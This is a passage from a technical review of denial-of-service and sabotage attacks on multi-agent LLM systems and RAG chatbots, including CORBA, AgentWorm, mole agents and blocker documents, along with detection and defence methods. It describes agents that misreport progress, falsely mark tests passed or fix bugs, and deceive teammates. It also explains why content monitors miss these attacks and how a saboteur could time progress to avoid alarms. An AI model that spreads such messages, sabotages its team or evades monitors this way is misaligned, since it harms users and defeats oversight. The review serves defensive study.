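| Star | 95% | 78% | 44% | 3.9 |
| Random | 72% | 46% | not known | 6.2 |

The fourth column is a calculation that tests the researchers' explanation. They think the simpler attack blocks only the agents directly linked to the entry agent. If *N* agents have *E* two-way links and the attack starts at a random agent, the entry agent and its neighbours make up an average share of

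(*N* + 2*E*) / *N*²

The published percentages are all multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests ten runs with six agents. A chain of six has five links, so the predicted share is 16/36, or 44%. The simpler attack blocked 45% in the chain and also came close to the predicted share in the cycle and the tree. The explanation therefore fits well in three of the four networks where it can be checked. In the fourth, the star, the simpler attack did far better than predicted. That would make sense if most runs started at the central agent, which is linked to all the others.

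CORBA also spread fastest in the star network, because no two agents there are more than two links apart. Many real systems have this shape, with one coordinating agent that hands out work. CORBA did worst in random networks, probably because some agents had no connection to the entry agent. The formal condition excludes these agents, but they count as unblocked in the success rate.

The preprint claims that the attack can spread across arbitrary networks, but later tests found that its success also depends on the agents' roles. An, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran CORBA in *ACIArena*, varying both the roles and the links between agents. One set of agents had instructions to verify facts, another to solve advanced maths problems step by step, and a third to design and review software. In the same network, CORBA succeeded almost every time with some roles and hardly at all with others. The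 links determine which agents a message can reach, but an agent's other instructions affect whether it obeys the message.

### Why the content checks missed it

A safety filter checks for harmful content, and a request to pass on a message isn't harmful in itself. A chatbot that isn't connected to other agents will at worst give a pointless reply. The harm arises only when many agents comply, so a filter that checks one text at a time doesn't detect it.

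Zhou and colleagues tried three kinds of check. In the first, a language model rated the attack text for danger on a scale from 0 to 1. In the second, a monitor inside the multi-agent system rated the agents' messages on the same scale. The third measured perplexity, which is high for the jumbled text in optimised blocker documents. The ranges across the models were:

| Check | No attack | CORBA | Simpler attack |
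|---|---|---|---|
| Danger rating of the text | 0.004–0.006 | 0.004–0.13 | 0.08–0.33 |
| Danger rating by the monitor | 0.005 | 0.07–0.23 | 0.42–0.79 |
| Perplexity | 1.71–1.93 | 1.71–1.95 | 1.78–3.92 |

Perplexity did not help distinguish CORBA from normal text. CORBA is written in ordinary sentences, so its perplexity was within about 1% of normal on each of the three models used to measure it.

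The evidence against the monitor is weaker. The researchers describe its result as an interception rate below 0.25, but these figures are danger ratings, and a rating of 0.23 doesn't mean that the monitor caught 23% of attacks. CORBA's ratings were 14 to 46 times as high as those for normal conversation. An alarm set at 0.05 might have caught most of the attacks, but it would be practical only if harmless conversations rarely scored above 0.05. The study reports only average ratings, which don't show how often that happened.

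The monitor also had the wrong instructions for this attack. Its prompt listed violence, pornography and "various safety hazards" as things to watch for, but didn't mention repetition or agents that had stopped working on their task. The results show only that a filter built for harmful content detects CORBA poorly. Other detectors could do better, since even a simple program can check whether four agents have sent the same paragraph five times.

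Checking who sent a message doesn't help much either, because after the first step every copy of a contagious message comes from a legitimate agent in the network. *MESA* (2026) points out that authentication between agents can confirm a sender's identity but not whether an attacker has compromised that sender.

### Lost work and wasted computing

CORBA only partly fits the working definition. It works through its meaning, since agents would have no reason to copy gibberish of the same length. But the blocked agents keep generating text instead of stopping as they would if they refused.

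The waste can grow quickly with the size of the team. If *n* blocked agents each send a copy to all the others, they send *n*(*n* − 1) copies per turn, which is 6 for a team of three and 90 for a team of ten. Each copy also lengthens the receiver's context, so the next turn takes more computation. Zhou and colleagues say the attack consumes excessive resources but publish no count of tokens or computing time, so the ratio *c* is unknown. The value of *c* depends mostly on when the software ends the run. A limit of 20 turns would keep the waste small, but the task would still be unfinished.

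Unlike a run of polite refusals, an endless exchange of messages between agents should be visible to defenders in the usual measures of cost and response time. Zhou and colleagues suggest monitoring resource use for this reason, though they didn't test it.

### Contagious messages on newer agent systems

Nobody seems to have published a test of CORBA on the leading models of 2026. An and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, citing the cost of newer models. In the same study, GPT-4o was more vulnerable than the smaller GPT-4o-mini to attacks meant to disrupt a team of agents, so better models may not solve the problem by themselves.

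The best evidence on current software comes from an attack that spreads in a similar way but does different damage. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-copying message on OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs personal agents and connects them to chat services, and which had more than 40,000 active installations. The message gets an agent to write new instructions into the configuration file it reads at the start of every session. The agent then runs the attacker's command and passes the instructions on to other agents in its chats.

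The full cycle succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models. The version closest to CORBA, in which an agent sends the instructions as text, succeeded in 96% of trials on Minimax-M2.5 but 31% on Kimi-K2.5. Contagion between agents therefore still works on models from late 2025 and 2026, though its success rate varies widely by model.

The text version also became weaker as it spread. It got through an average of 3.0 steps out of a maximum of five, compared with 4.1 for a link to a web page and 4.8 for an add-on package. Agents pass on a link or package unchanged, but a language model tends to alter a text when rewriting it. In these tests, an order from a coordinator gradually turned into a suggestion from a colleague. CORBA has the same problem, because its message stops spreading if an agent summarises it and leaves out the request to copy it. Its instruction to copy the whole message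 guards against this, but the researchers tested it only on small networks.

Storing the instructions in a file makes them last much longer. The AgentWorm text was still in the configuration file after five restarts in all 90 trials where this was checked. CORBA exists only in the agents' conversations, so restarting all the agents with empty contexts should remove it.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how far their attack could spread among 40,000 agents if operators kept cleaning up infected ones. Suppose each infected agent contacts *k* others per cycle, each contact succeeds with probability *p*, and operators clean up a share γ of the infected agents per cycle. The infected share then settles at

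1 − [−ln(1 − γ)] / ln(1 + *kp*)

If each agent has five contacts and the attack succeeds 40% of the time, as it does against the most resistant model, cleaning up 5% of infected agents per cycle leaves 95% of the network infected. Cleaning up half of them per cycle still leaves 37% infected, because their neighbours soon reinfect them, as in the four-agent chain. These figures come from a formula that treats all agents as equally connected, not from a real outbreak. The researchers expect the attack to spread more slowly in real chats, where other messages dilute it and people may notice it.

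Agents can also block one another without copying anything. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) describes an attack on CrewAI, another toolkit for agent teams. When a shopping agent tries to read customer reviews on the attacker's website, the attacker claims that a second agent has to verify the request. The second agent opens another of the attacker's pages, which contains instructions to hand the task back to the first. The two agents pass the task back and forth until they reach their step limit and the run crashes. A single agent isn't vulnerable to this attack because it has no other agent to delegate to.

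### Defences proposed since

An and colleagues tested several defences against a group of disruptive attacks, in some of which one agent misleads the others without spreading a message. One attack is a fake alert that the user is malicious and that the agents must refuse every instruction and send each other only warnings. It resembles the false safety warnings that halt robots. AutoGen teams running GPT-4o-mini solved 51% of coding tasks normally and 4% when attacked without a defence, so *u* was about 0.09.

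Two of the defences concentrate on the user's task instead of looking for suspicious text. One repeats the task after the incoming text. The other, which An and colleagues propose themselves, is called ACI-Sentinel. After each step, a language model copies out only the sentences that bear on the user's question and deletes the rest. This ought to suit CORBA, whose message has nothing to do with any task. The results for coding tasks were:

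| Team design | Measure | No defence | Task repeated | ACI-Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Attacks that succeeded | 80% | 0% | 7% |
| MetaGPT | Tasks solved under attack | 9% | 59% | 44% |
| AutoGen | Attacks that succeeded | 96% | 79% | 83% |
| AutoGen | Tasks solved under attack | 4% | 14% | 7% |
| AgentVerse | Attacks that succeeded | 60% | 60% | 74% |
| AgentVerse | Tasks solved under attack | 25% | 24% | 16% |

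Both defences worked for MetaGPT, whose agents follow a fixed series of roles. Neither helped AutoGen much, and ACI-Sentinel made the results for AgentVerse worse. A defence that works for one team of agents may therefore fail for another. The figures also combine several attacks, so they don't show how well either defence would work against CORBA alone.

The defences in the AgentWorm study are less suited to CORBA. Written security rules reduced the worm's success rate from 65% to 37% at best. Running the agent's tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the software discards after each session, reduced it to zero because the new instructions never reached the real configuration file. CORBA doesn't need to change any file, so a sandbox would probably not affect it. Agents whose commands were blocked could no longer run the attacker's command, but they still passed the message on.

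Monitoring the messages between agents may also miss contagious text that spreads outside them. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the security of agent teams, includes an attack that spreads through a shared codebase. One agent writes the text into a file, and the next agent to work on the file reads it.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *INFA-Guard* that earlier defences looked only for the original attacker and overlooked the agents it had converted. In one of their tests, the success rate of attacks through malicious tools was 30% higher after three rounds when the defence treated only the attacker than when it also treated the converted agents.

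INFA-Guard turns each agent's messages into vectors and looks for sudden changes from one round to the next. It also uses the connections between agents, since a converted agent is likely to be connected to the agent that converted it. It then replaces the suspected attacker with a copy of a healthy agent and has a language model remove the harmful parts of the converted agents' replies. With GPT-4o-mini, this reduced the success rate of the tool attacks from 67.5% to 2.1%.

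The INFA-Guard experiments covered misleading prompts, malicious tools and poisoned memories, but not CORBA. A blocked agent's messages change abruptly, so the detector might well flag them. The repair step is more doubtful, because under CORBA a converted agent sends the same message as the original attacker. The distinction between them therefore matters less, and removing the harmful part of the agent's reply would leave almost nothing. INFA-Guard also needs at least one healthy agent to copy, so it would have to act before the message reached the whole team. Hop limits and quarantine restrict how far any message can travel, so they don't depend on recognising the attack first.

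## One disruptive agent in a team

CORBA stops a team by making every agent copy the same message. A single agent can also keep a team from finishing its work without converting the others, through messages that look like ordinary teamwork. Suppose five agents have to write and approve a short program. One of them could:

- report that the others have agreed on a design when they haven't
- cite a company coding standard that doesn't exist
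- object to the finished program and ask for another round of checks
- answer a simple question with a long discussion of rare cases
- mark a test as passed without running it

An honest agent might also ask for more checks or misstate a standard by mistake, so no single message is proof of sabotage. Together, such messages can leave the team with the wrong program or none. An attacker may have written the agent's instructions, planted text that it read or altered its model, but a faulty agent can do the same damage.

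### The mole experiments

In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) placed one such agent in teams that ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agent had secret instructions to use one of four tactics: argue for a defensible but inferior solution, shift the discussion to a slightly different question, present an invented fact as common knowledge, or delay the work with excessive detail.

The researchers tried each tactic in teams of equal peers who discussed and voted, teams with a central coordinator, and layered teams in which agents passed work down to a final checker. Each team answered 100 questions from each of six sets, which covered general knowledge, maths, programming and biographies. Averaging the published results over the six sets gives:

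| Tactic | Correct, peers | Correct, coordinator | Correct, layers | Tokens relative to no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 71% | 76% | 1 |
| Inferior solution | 67% | 62% | 67% | 1.01–1.12 |
| Changed question | 64% | 64% | 65% | 0.93–1.02 |
| Invented fact | 57% | 61% | 64% | 1.02–1.08 |
| Delay | 75% | 71% | 75% | 1.25–1.56 |

The delaying agent hardly affected accuracy but increased resource use, so its tactic is a mild form of resource exhaustion. The other three tactics fit semantic denial of service better, because they reduced useful output while token use stayed about the same. But the ratio *u* still averaged between 0.75 and 0.90, so the mole damaged the teams' work without stopping it. The worst result was in programming, where changing the question reduced the peers' accuracy from 84% to 51%.

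### Agents that repeat or misdirect actions

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Agents*, tried to make agents malfunction outright. They added a command to the user's request that told the agent either to keep repeating its last action or to do something irrelevant. Most of the tests used an emulator, in which a language model played the part of email services and other tools. On 144 tasks, the command to repeat had these effects:

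| Model | Tasks failed, no attack | Tasks failed, repetition | *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.3% | 59.4% | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 32.1% | 0.75 |
| Claude 2 | 10.5% | 88.1% | 0.13 |

The command to do something irrelevant had a weaker effect, raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure rate to 26.4%. These figures depend on the agents' own reports of whether they had finished, and the researchers checked only a sample of those reports.

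In the team tests, the attacker controlled one agent and reached the others only through its output. These tests are more relevant here than attacks that edit the user's request, which already require a lot of control. When one email agent wrote to another, the repetition attack worked in 30% of cases and the irrelevant-action attack in 50%. When a spreadsheet agent sent its results to an email agent, the rates were 80% and 75%. The spreadsheet agent had ignored every command that the researchers planted in its files, so testing each agent alone wouldn't have revealed how easily one could disrupt another.

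Checks for harmful content missed these attacks, as they missed CORBA. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models whether an instruction was harmful or broke a policy, the models recognised 90% of the planted commands to cause direct harm and all of the ones to steal data, but none of the ones to repeat an action or do something irrelevant. When asked about deliberate malfunction instead, the models caught 20% of the repetition attacks if shown the whole request, but still none of the commands to do something irrelevant.

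### What one agent can do to a vote

A team can limit a bad agent's influence by voting. Suppose five agents decide independently and each is right 80% of the time. If *m* of them are saboteurs that always vote for the wrong answer, and a decision needs *k* votes, the chance of a correct decision is

P = Σ C(5 − *m*, *i*) × 0.8^*i* × 0.2^(5 − *m* − *i*), for *i* from *k* to 5 − *m*

where C(5 − *m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* honest agents are right. This gives:

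| Votes needed | No saboteur | One saboteur | Two saboteurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 82% | 51% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 41% | 0% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Majority voting tolerates one saboteur fairly well. A stricter rule makes it harder for the team to approve a wrong answer, but gives each objector more power. If the team must be unanimous, one agent can block every decision by continuing to object. The team then has no answer, which is a loss of availability. A saboteur who swings a majority vote usually causes a wrong answer instead.

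### When agents persuade one another

Agents in a team usually read one another's arguments before they vote, so the saboteur can influence more than its own vote. Suppose it persuades each of the four honest agents with probability *s*. Each of them is then right with probability

0.8 × (1 − *s*)

At *s* = 0.4, each honest agent is right 48% of the time, and the chance of a correct majority falls from 82% to 28%. At that rate of persuasion, a correct majority remains less likely than not however many honest agents are added, because each is right less than half the time.

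One convincing message can also mislead everyone at once. If the saboteur persuades all four agents in 40% of discussions and nobody in the rest, the team reaches a correct majority 49% of the time. Adding honest agents would raise that figure, but never above 60%.

Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, measured persuasion rates of about this size in small models. They altered one agent in a group of five in two steps:

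1. They trained its model to prefer long answers full of supporting evidence to short ones.
2. They edited the model's parameters to replace one fact, for example so that a baseball player became a footballer.

The agent's instructions stayed harmless and its score on a broad knowledge test barely changed, so neither would reveal that it was disruptive. After three rounds of discussion, the other four agents gave the false answer in 38–51% of cases on one set of facts and 22–43% on another, depending on the model, up from almost none beforehand. Invented evidence was especially effective, raising the rate at which Vicuna 7B repeated a false claim from 48% to 87%.

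Removing the altered agent didn't undo the damage if the others had saved the conversation. When they later retrieved parts of it to answer questions, they still gave the false answer in 27–51% of cases on the first set.

A false fact mainly harms integrity, but it can also stop work that depends on it. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a team accepts a recommendation for a software library that doesn't exist, and the finished program fails to run.

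The two studies differ on whether larger teams resist better. Ju and colleagues found that the altered agent persuaded a single partner 46% of the time but agents in a group of ten only 29% of the time. In Xie and colleagues' mole study, accuracy at programming fell from 56% to 31% as the team grew from three agents to six, and it also fell as the discussion got longer. They describe no honest teams of the same sizes, so larger teams may have been worse at the task even without a mole. The tactic may also matter, because several honest agents can contradict a false fact but may all build on a changed question.

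Agents can also lose their independence without a saboteur. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one case in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view and another in which the agents settled on a midpoint between their estimates.

### Which team structures hold up

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared chains, in which each agent passes its work to the next, with flat teams of equals and with hierarchies. They tested two systems of each kind, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. To create a faulty agent, they either rewrote its instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes directly into its messages.

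*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) tested the same three structures with faulty messages instead of a faulty agent, and its ranking is different:

| Structure | Loss of performance, Huang and colleagues | Tasks completed, *When Messages Go Wrong* |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| Flat | 10.5% | 53.0% |
| Hierarchy | 5.5% | 3.2% |

The two studies' explanations are compatible. In the hierarchies that Huang and colleagues tested, a senior agent saw answers from several agents working on the same problem, so it could reject a bad one. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, the flat team did better because correct information reached later agents by a second route, which the chain and the hierarchy lacked. A second source that the fault hasn't affected therefore seems to protect a team, whether or not the team has a leader.

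The 5.5% figure also needs some caution. It matches the averages in the body of the study by Huang and colleagues, but their conclusion lists losses of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchy under the two methods, which can't average 5.5%.

A second route doesn't prevent every failure. In a matched set of runs from *When Messages Go Wrong*, the flat team failed 32% of the time and the other two teams about 95%. Silent failures made up 52% of the flat team's failures but only 18–19% of the others'. Multiplying these figures shows that about 17% of runs failed silently under every structure, so the second route mostly prevented failures that somebody would have noticed anyway.

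The damage also depended on the task and the faulty agent's position. Huang and colleagues found that performance fell by 22.6% in programming but only 4.7% in translation, where a small mistake spoils less of the result. In two systems, faults did more harm in the agent that assigned the work than in the agent that carried it out. In all six systems, a code comment that falsely marked a bug as fixed could lead the other agents to accept the faulty program. An attacker could exploit this with a false status report alone.

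In one three-agent chain, a faulty agent reduced the programming score from 76.2% to 43.3%. Instructing the agents to challenge one another and adding an inspector to correct their messages raised it to 75.0%. Wary agents can also reject good work, but teams with these defenses scored about as well as before when no agent was faulty.

All four sabotage studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so their rates describe older models. Their results also suggest that better models could help both attackers and defenders. GPT-4 resisted commands to repeat actions better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. But when Huang and colleagues rewrote an agent's instructions, the average loss rose from 11.4% on GPT-3.5 to 18.2% on GPT-4o, because the newer model was better at carrying out the sabotage it was instructed to do. When the researchers inserted the mistakes themselves, GPT-4o teams lost 11.3% and GPT-3.5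 teams lost 12.1%, so the newer model was only slightly better at recovering from those mistakes.

### Why ordinary failures hide sabotage

Sabotage by one agent can be hard to detect because teams of agents often fail without it. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) found failure rates between 41% and 86.7% across seven multi-agent systems that were not under attack.

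To see how much this matters, suppose one team in 100 contains a saboteur who makes 90% of its tasks fail. If honest teams fail 41% of the time, the probability that a team with a failed task has a saboteur is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.41) ≈ 2%

If honest teams failed only 1% of the time, one failure would raise the probability that a team has a saboteur to 48%. When honest teams fail 41% of the time, it takes six independent failures in a row to raise that probability above 50%. A saboteur that spoils fewer tasks can stay hidden for longer.

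Sabotage and ordinary failure also have overlapping symptoms. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used Cemri and colleagues' categories to classify failures in its own agents' runs, and found rates of 7.4% for task derailment and 9.1% for incorrect verification. A mole who changes the question or falsely approves a result would leave the same traces. Repetition is an even weaker clue, since with Gemini 3 Flash, 71% of successful runs contained repeated steps, compared with 59% of failed ones.

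Even when a team gives no answer, the cause may not be a disruptive agent. *MASLab* (2025) examined errors by AgentVerse, one of the systems Huang and colleagues tested, when it ran on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On three sets of questions, 22–57% of the errors were formatting failures that left no final answer. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that failed runs often finish without an error signal, and that language models asked to judge the cause may disagree. Finding the cause is harder still when the agents have different owners, because nobody can inspect every agent's private information and instructions.

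*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists dogmatic disagreement, or refusal to revise, among the rarest causes of failure in 3,211 failed runs. An agent that blocks every unanimous decision may therefore be easier to notice than one that quietly misreports its progress.

Xie and colleagues also built a detector for moles. It uses a language model to score each agent's messages for personality traits such as honesty, look for changes, and question agents in ways meant to expose a hidden aim. The detector found up to 95% of agents that made no effort to hide their sabotage. Delay was the hardest tactic to recognise because it looks like thoroughness. In teams of peers, the detector found only 56% of the delaying agents, and about a quarter of the agents it flagged in those tests were innocent.

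## Detecting the loss of useful output

An operator who can't tell which agent is sabotaging a team can still check whether the team finishes its tasks. The same check works for the other attacks, since they all reduce useful output. Looking for the text that causes the loss is less reliable. Perplexity filters miss blocker documents written in ordinary prose, and content monitors gave CORBA low danger ratings. Zhang and colleagues benchmarked attacks on RAG systems and found that defences built to detect planted documents had a negligible effect on most attacks.

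### What to count

The signs of lost output differ between systems, and so do the rates at which they occur without an attack:

| System | What to count | Control baseline in earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
| RAG chatbot | Refusals and evasive replies | 7–51 of 100 questions unanswered |
| Safety filter | Harmless requests rejected | 0.05–34% |
| Reasoning model | Empty or cut-off answers | Depends on the token limit |
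| Robot | Full stops, false alerts, acknowledgements without action | Full stops under 0.5%, but acknowledgements 5–25% on Qwen |
| Team of agents | Unfinished tasks, repeated messages | 41–87% of tasks failed |

A raw failure rate means little without the baseline. Suppose a team of agents normally fails 41% of its tasks and this week fails 70%. Comparing the successes gives

*u* = (1 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.41) = 0.51

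so the team has lost about half of its useful output.

An operator who tracks only one symptom can mistake a change in symptoms for a recovery. For example, a robot may stop less often but waste its turns on acknowledgements. A chatbot under the DEJA attack gives useless replies instead of refusals.

### Deciding whether a response was useful

A program can count empty answers exactly, but recognising a refusal takes some judgement. The simplest method is string matching, which searches each response for phrases such as "I cannot" and misses refusals that use other words. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), string matching matched human judgements on 90.0% of responses, and a trained classifier matched them on 96.3%. Pairs of human readers agreed with each other on 90–95% of responses, so no method is likely to score much higher.

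String matching also flags useful answers. The phrase list in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) includes "I don't" and "I apologize", so it would flag a reply that apologises for a delay and then solves the problem. In that study, people also reviewed the responses.

A language model can act as the judge instead and recognise refusals that use no stock phrase. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), such a judge matched the agreed human label on 95 of 100 responses. When judges are wrong, they may tend to mistake answers for refusals. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), two judge models gave the same verdict on 89 responses, and a human reader agreed with 81 of those verdicts. Seven of the other eight responses were answers that the judges had called full or partial refusals. The sample was deliberately difficult, so error rates on ordinary responses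 should be lower. *Think Before Refusal* warns that a judge model may also refuse to do the judging.

Written rules help a judge classify borderline replies. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), the judge counted a reply that hedged without saying anything substantive as a refusal, and a request for clarification as ambiguous. The hedging rule would catch many of DEJA's replies.

Even a good judge produces many false alarms when refusals are rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 queries end in a refusal, and the judge detects 95% of the refusals but wrongly flags 2% of the answers. It will flag 190 refusals and 196 answers. These errors matter less when an operator compares today's count with a baseline from the same judge, because they affect both. If the judge changes, the operator has to measure the baseline again.

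A task check evaluates the result, such as whether a program passes its tests or a booking exists, rather than the wording of the response. It detects wrong answers as well as refusals. It can still give the wrong verdict, because a faulty program may pass weak tests and a strict check may reject a valid solution that its designer didn't expect. Many questions to a chatbot have no result that software can check.

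### Why totals hide a targeted attack

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 queries a day and refuses 2% of them, or 200. Even if nothing changes, the daily count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

If an attacker plants a blocker document that jams 60% of the questions on a topic users ask about 20 times a day, the system refuses about 12 more questions a day. An increase from 200 daily refusals to 212 is within normal variation.

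The same 12 refusals are obvious in the figures for that topic alone. With 20 questions a day and a 2% refusal rate, the operator would expect 0.4 refusals a day and now sees about 12. If the underlying rate were still 2%, the chance of seeing that many would be less than one in a trillion.

An operator who watches every topic has to allow for coincidences, because with enough topics some will have a bad day. If all 10,000 queries fall into topics of this size, there are 500 of them, and the expected number of false alarms depends on the threshold:

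| Refusals that trigger an alarm | False alarms per day, all topics |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.02 |

With a threshold of five, the operator gets a false alarm about once every seven weeks and detects this attack on more than 99% of days. But in real traffic, refusals come in clusters, and some topics always produce more of them than others, so each topic needs its own baseline.

Topics can also be too broad. A jamming blocker affects one exact wording, and perhaps only three of the day's 20 questions use it. The topic would then have about two refusals a day, which is too few for an alarm. But over a week the count would be about 15 instead of an expected 2.8, so a weekly check would find the attack after several days of damage. Counting refusals won't help much with a question that somebody asks once a month.

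### Test questions with known answers

Monitoring real traffic detects an attack only after the system has failed some users. An operator can also send the system questions with known answers, perhaps every hour, and check the replies automatically. This detects evasive replies and wrong answers too.

The test questions have to go through the same search index, filters and model as the users' questions. Some should be requests the system ought to decline, because otherwise a broken filter that lets everything through would look like an improvement.

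Tests can miss an attack on any question they don't include. Even testing a similar question would probably not reveal a blocker document meant to jam the untested one. If users ask 5,000 different questions and the operator tests 200, an attacker who chooses at random has a 96% chance of picking an untested question.

Questions about complaints, bad reviews or criminal records are worth testing because somebody has a reason to suppress the answers. The operator can also replay a sample of questions that the system answered last month and look for new refusals, which covers wordings that no test designer would think of. An attack like Phantom, which blocks every question containing a company's name, is easier to catch because any test question with that name will trigger it. A backdoor triggered by a random string is the hardest to catch, since no sensible test would contain the string.

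### Finding the document responsible

An operator who finds a suspicious refusal can use leave-one-out testing to identify the cause. The operator repeats the question, each time leaving out a different one of the *k* retrieved documents. If the answer returns when one document is missing, that document was blocking it.

This takes *k* extra calls to the model for each refusal. With five documents, testing all 212 refusals in the example would add 1,060 calls, or about 11%, to the day's normal traffic. Testing only the 12 from the suspicious topic would add 60. Because the model's replies vary by chance, the operator should also repeat the question a few times with nothing removed, to check whether the model sometimes answers it anyway.

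Two blockers defeat the test, because whichever one the operator removes, the other still causes a refusal. Suppose document A contains the answer:

| Removed | B is a blocker | B and D are blockers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | refusal | refusal |
| A | refusal | refusal |
| B | answer | refusal |
| C | refusal | refusal |
| D | refusal | refusal |
| E | refusal | refusal |
| B and D | answer | answer |

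If two documents are blockers, removing every possible pair would find them, but this would take 10 more calls for five documents and 45 for ten. The test would still fail with three blockers. A spare blocker can also rank just below the retrieved documents and move into the retrieved set when the operator removes the first one.

Another option is to ask the question with each document separately, which still takes only *k* calls however many blockers there are. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *Who Taught the Lie?*, along with two systems built to trace planted texts. One of these systems is RAGForensics, from *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It uses a language model to judge whether each text is meant to induce the reported response, removes the texts judged to be, and searches again until it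 has *k* texts that it considers clean. Against attacks that plant a false answer, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones.

It failed against jamming. With five planted texts per question, the results were:

| Method | Planted texts missed, Natural Questions | Clean texts flagged, Natural Questions | Planted texts missed, HotpotQA | Clean texts flagged, HotpotQA |
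|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | 61% | 0% | 84% | 0% |
| Each text on its own | 4% | 4% | 9% | 2% |
| RAGOrigin | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

After the operator deleted everything that RAGForensics flagged, 68% of the jamming attacks on Natural Questions and 89% of those on HotpotQA still worked. Zhang and colleagues think that commands in the planted texts misled the judging model. This is a good reason to give any model that judges usefulness only the question and the response, without the retrieved documents.

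RAGOrigin, the system that *Who Taught the Lie?* introduces, relies less on a model's opinion of the text:

1. It ranks the knowledge base by similarity to the question and divides the ranking into groups of *k* texts.
2. It asks the question with one group at a time, starting from the top, until half of the groups tried no longer produce the refusal.
3. It gives each text in those groups three scores: its similarity to the question, how well a language model can predict the question from it, and how probable it makes the refusal.
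4. It puts the three scores on a common scale, averages them, and splits the texts into two clusters. The cluster with the higher average is the suspected poison.

RAGOrigin starts with whole groups, so it can find several planted texts at once, including spares that rank below the retrieved ones. Deleting the texts it flagged stopped every jamming attack on all five datasets. Each investigation took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost less than a tenth of a cent.

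These results probably overstate how well RAGOrigin would work on a live service. The experiments investigated only refusals that an attack had caused, but the last step always divides the texts into two clusters and labels one of them poisoned. If the refusal were legitimate, clean documents would be labeled as poisoned. The experiments also used a single refusal sentence, about not providing false or misleading information. Many blockers are designed to produce "I don't know" instead, and a group of clean texts that lacks the answer will produce the same reply. RAGOrigin might then keep adding groups without reaching its stopping point. Asking about each document on its own has the same weakness.

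Deleting a whole document can also be too drastic if somebody has added one bad sentence to a useful page. RAGCharacter, the method in *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), tries to locate the exact characters responsible. It needs a log of what the system retrieved and replied, so an operator has to start logging before an attack happens. According to the survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), other methods reduce the computation needed for tracing by using the model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the context affects the next token. Companies that rent a model usually can't see those weights.

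### Checking whether agents make progress

An agent can write long, relevant messages for an hour without getting any closer to finishing. A progress check ignores the messages and looks at the state of the task. The operator lists conditions that the finished work must meet, such as tests that pass or fields that contain valid data, and software counts how many of them hold after each step. If *g*(*t*) is that count after step *t*, the check raises an alarm when

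*g*(*t*) ≤ *g*(*t* − *w*)

which means that the last *w* steps have achieved nothing.

Operators can set *w* using runs without an attack. If 99% of successful runs never go more than 12 steps without meeting a new condition, setting *w* to 13 would interrupt about 1% of them. Agents that only copy CORBA to one another, or a robot that keeps acknowledging warnings while the table stays dirty, would set off the alarm after 13 steps. Counting repeated messages could raise the alarm sooner, but successful runs often contain repeated steps too.

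The software has to inspect the state itself rather than trust an agent's report, since a false comment that a bug was fixed can fool a whole team. It should also compare the state with the goal, not just with the previous state, because an agent that keeps adding and deleting the same line changes the state at every step without making progress. Research tasks are harder to check because an agent may need to read for a long time before it has anything to show. A saboteur who knows *w* can also prevent each alarm by allowing a little progress just before it is due.

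Anomaly detectors try to find individual bad steps without a list of conditions. Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *MAADBench*, tested 25 of them on teams of agents that solved puzzles modelled on escape rooms. Every action had a known correct result, and about a fifth of the 17,180 actions were wrong. The best ROC AUC scores, where 0.5 means guessing, depended on how many examples the detector had learned from:

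| Examples available to the detector | Best score |
|---|---|
| None (a language model judges each action) | 0.60 |
| Correct actions only | 0.70 |
| A few labelled errors | 0.80 |
| A fully labelled training set | 0.88 |

Detectors with these scores can miss many incorrect actions and still raise frequent false alarms. If their ratings of correct and incorrect actions follow normal distributions with equal spread, a detector that scores 0.88 and flags 5% of correct actions will catch about half of the incorrect ones. One that scores 0.60 will catch about 10%. In a run of 20 correct actions, a 5% false-alarm rate per action gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

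The errors in Ma and colleagues' tests were the agents' own mistakes, so the scores don't show how well the detectors would find sabotage. An operator is also unlikely to have labelled examples of a new attack, and detectors without labelled errors were often worse at spotting mistakes in puzzles the agents failed than in puzzles they solved anyway. This is a reason to check directly whether the task was completed.

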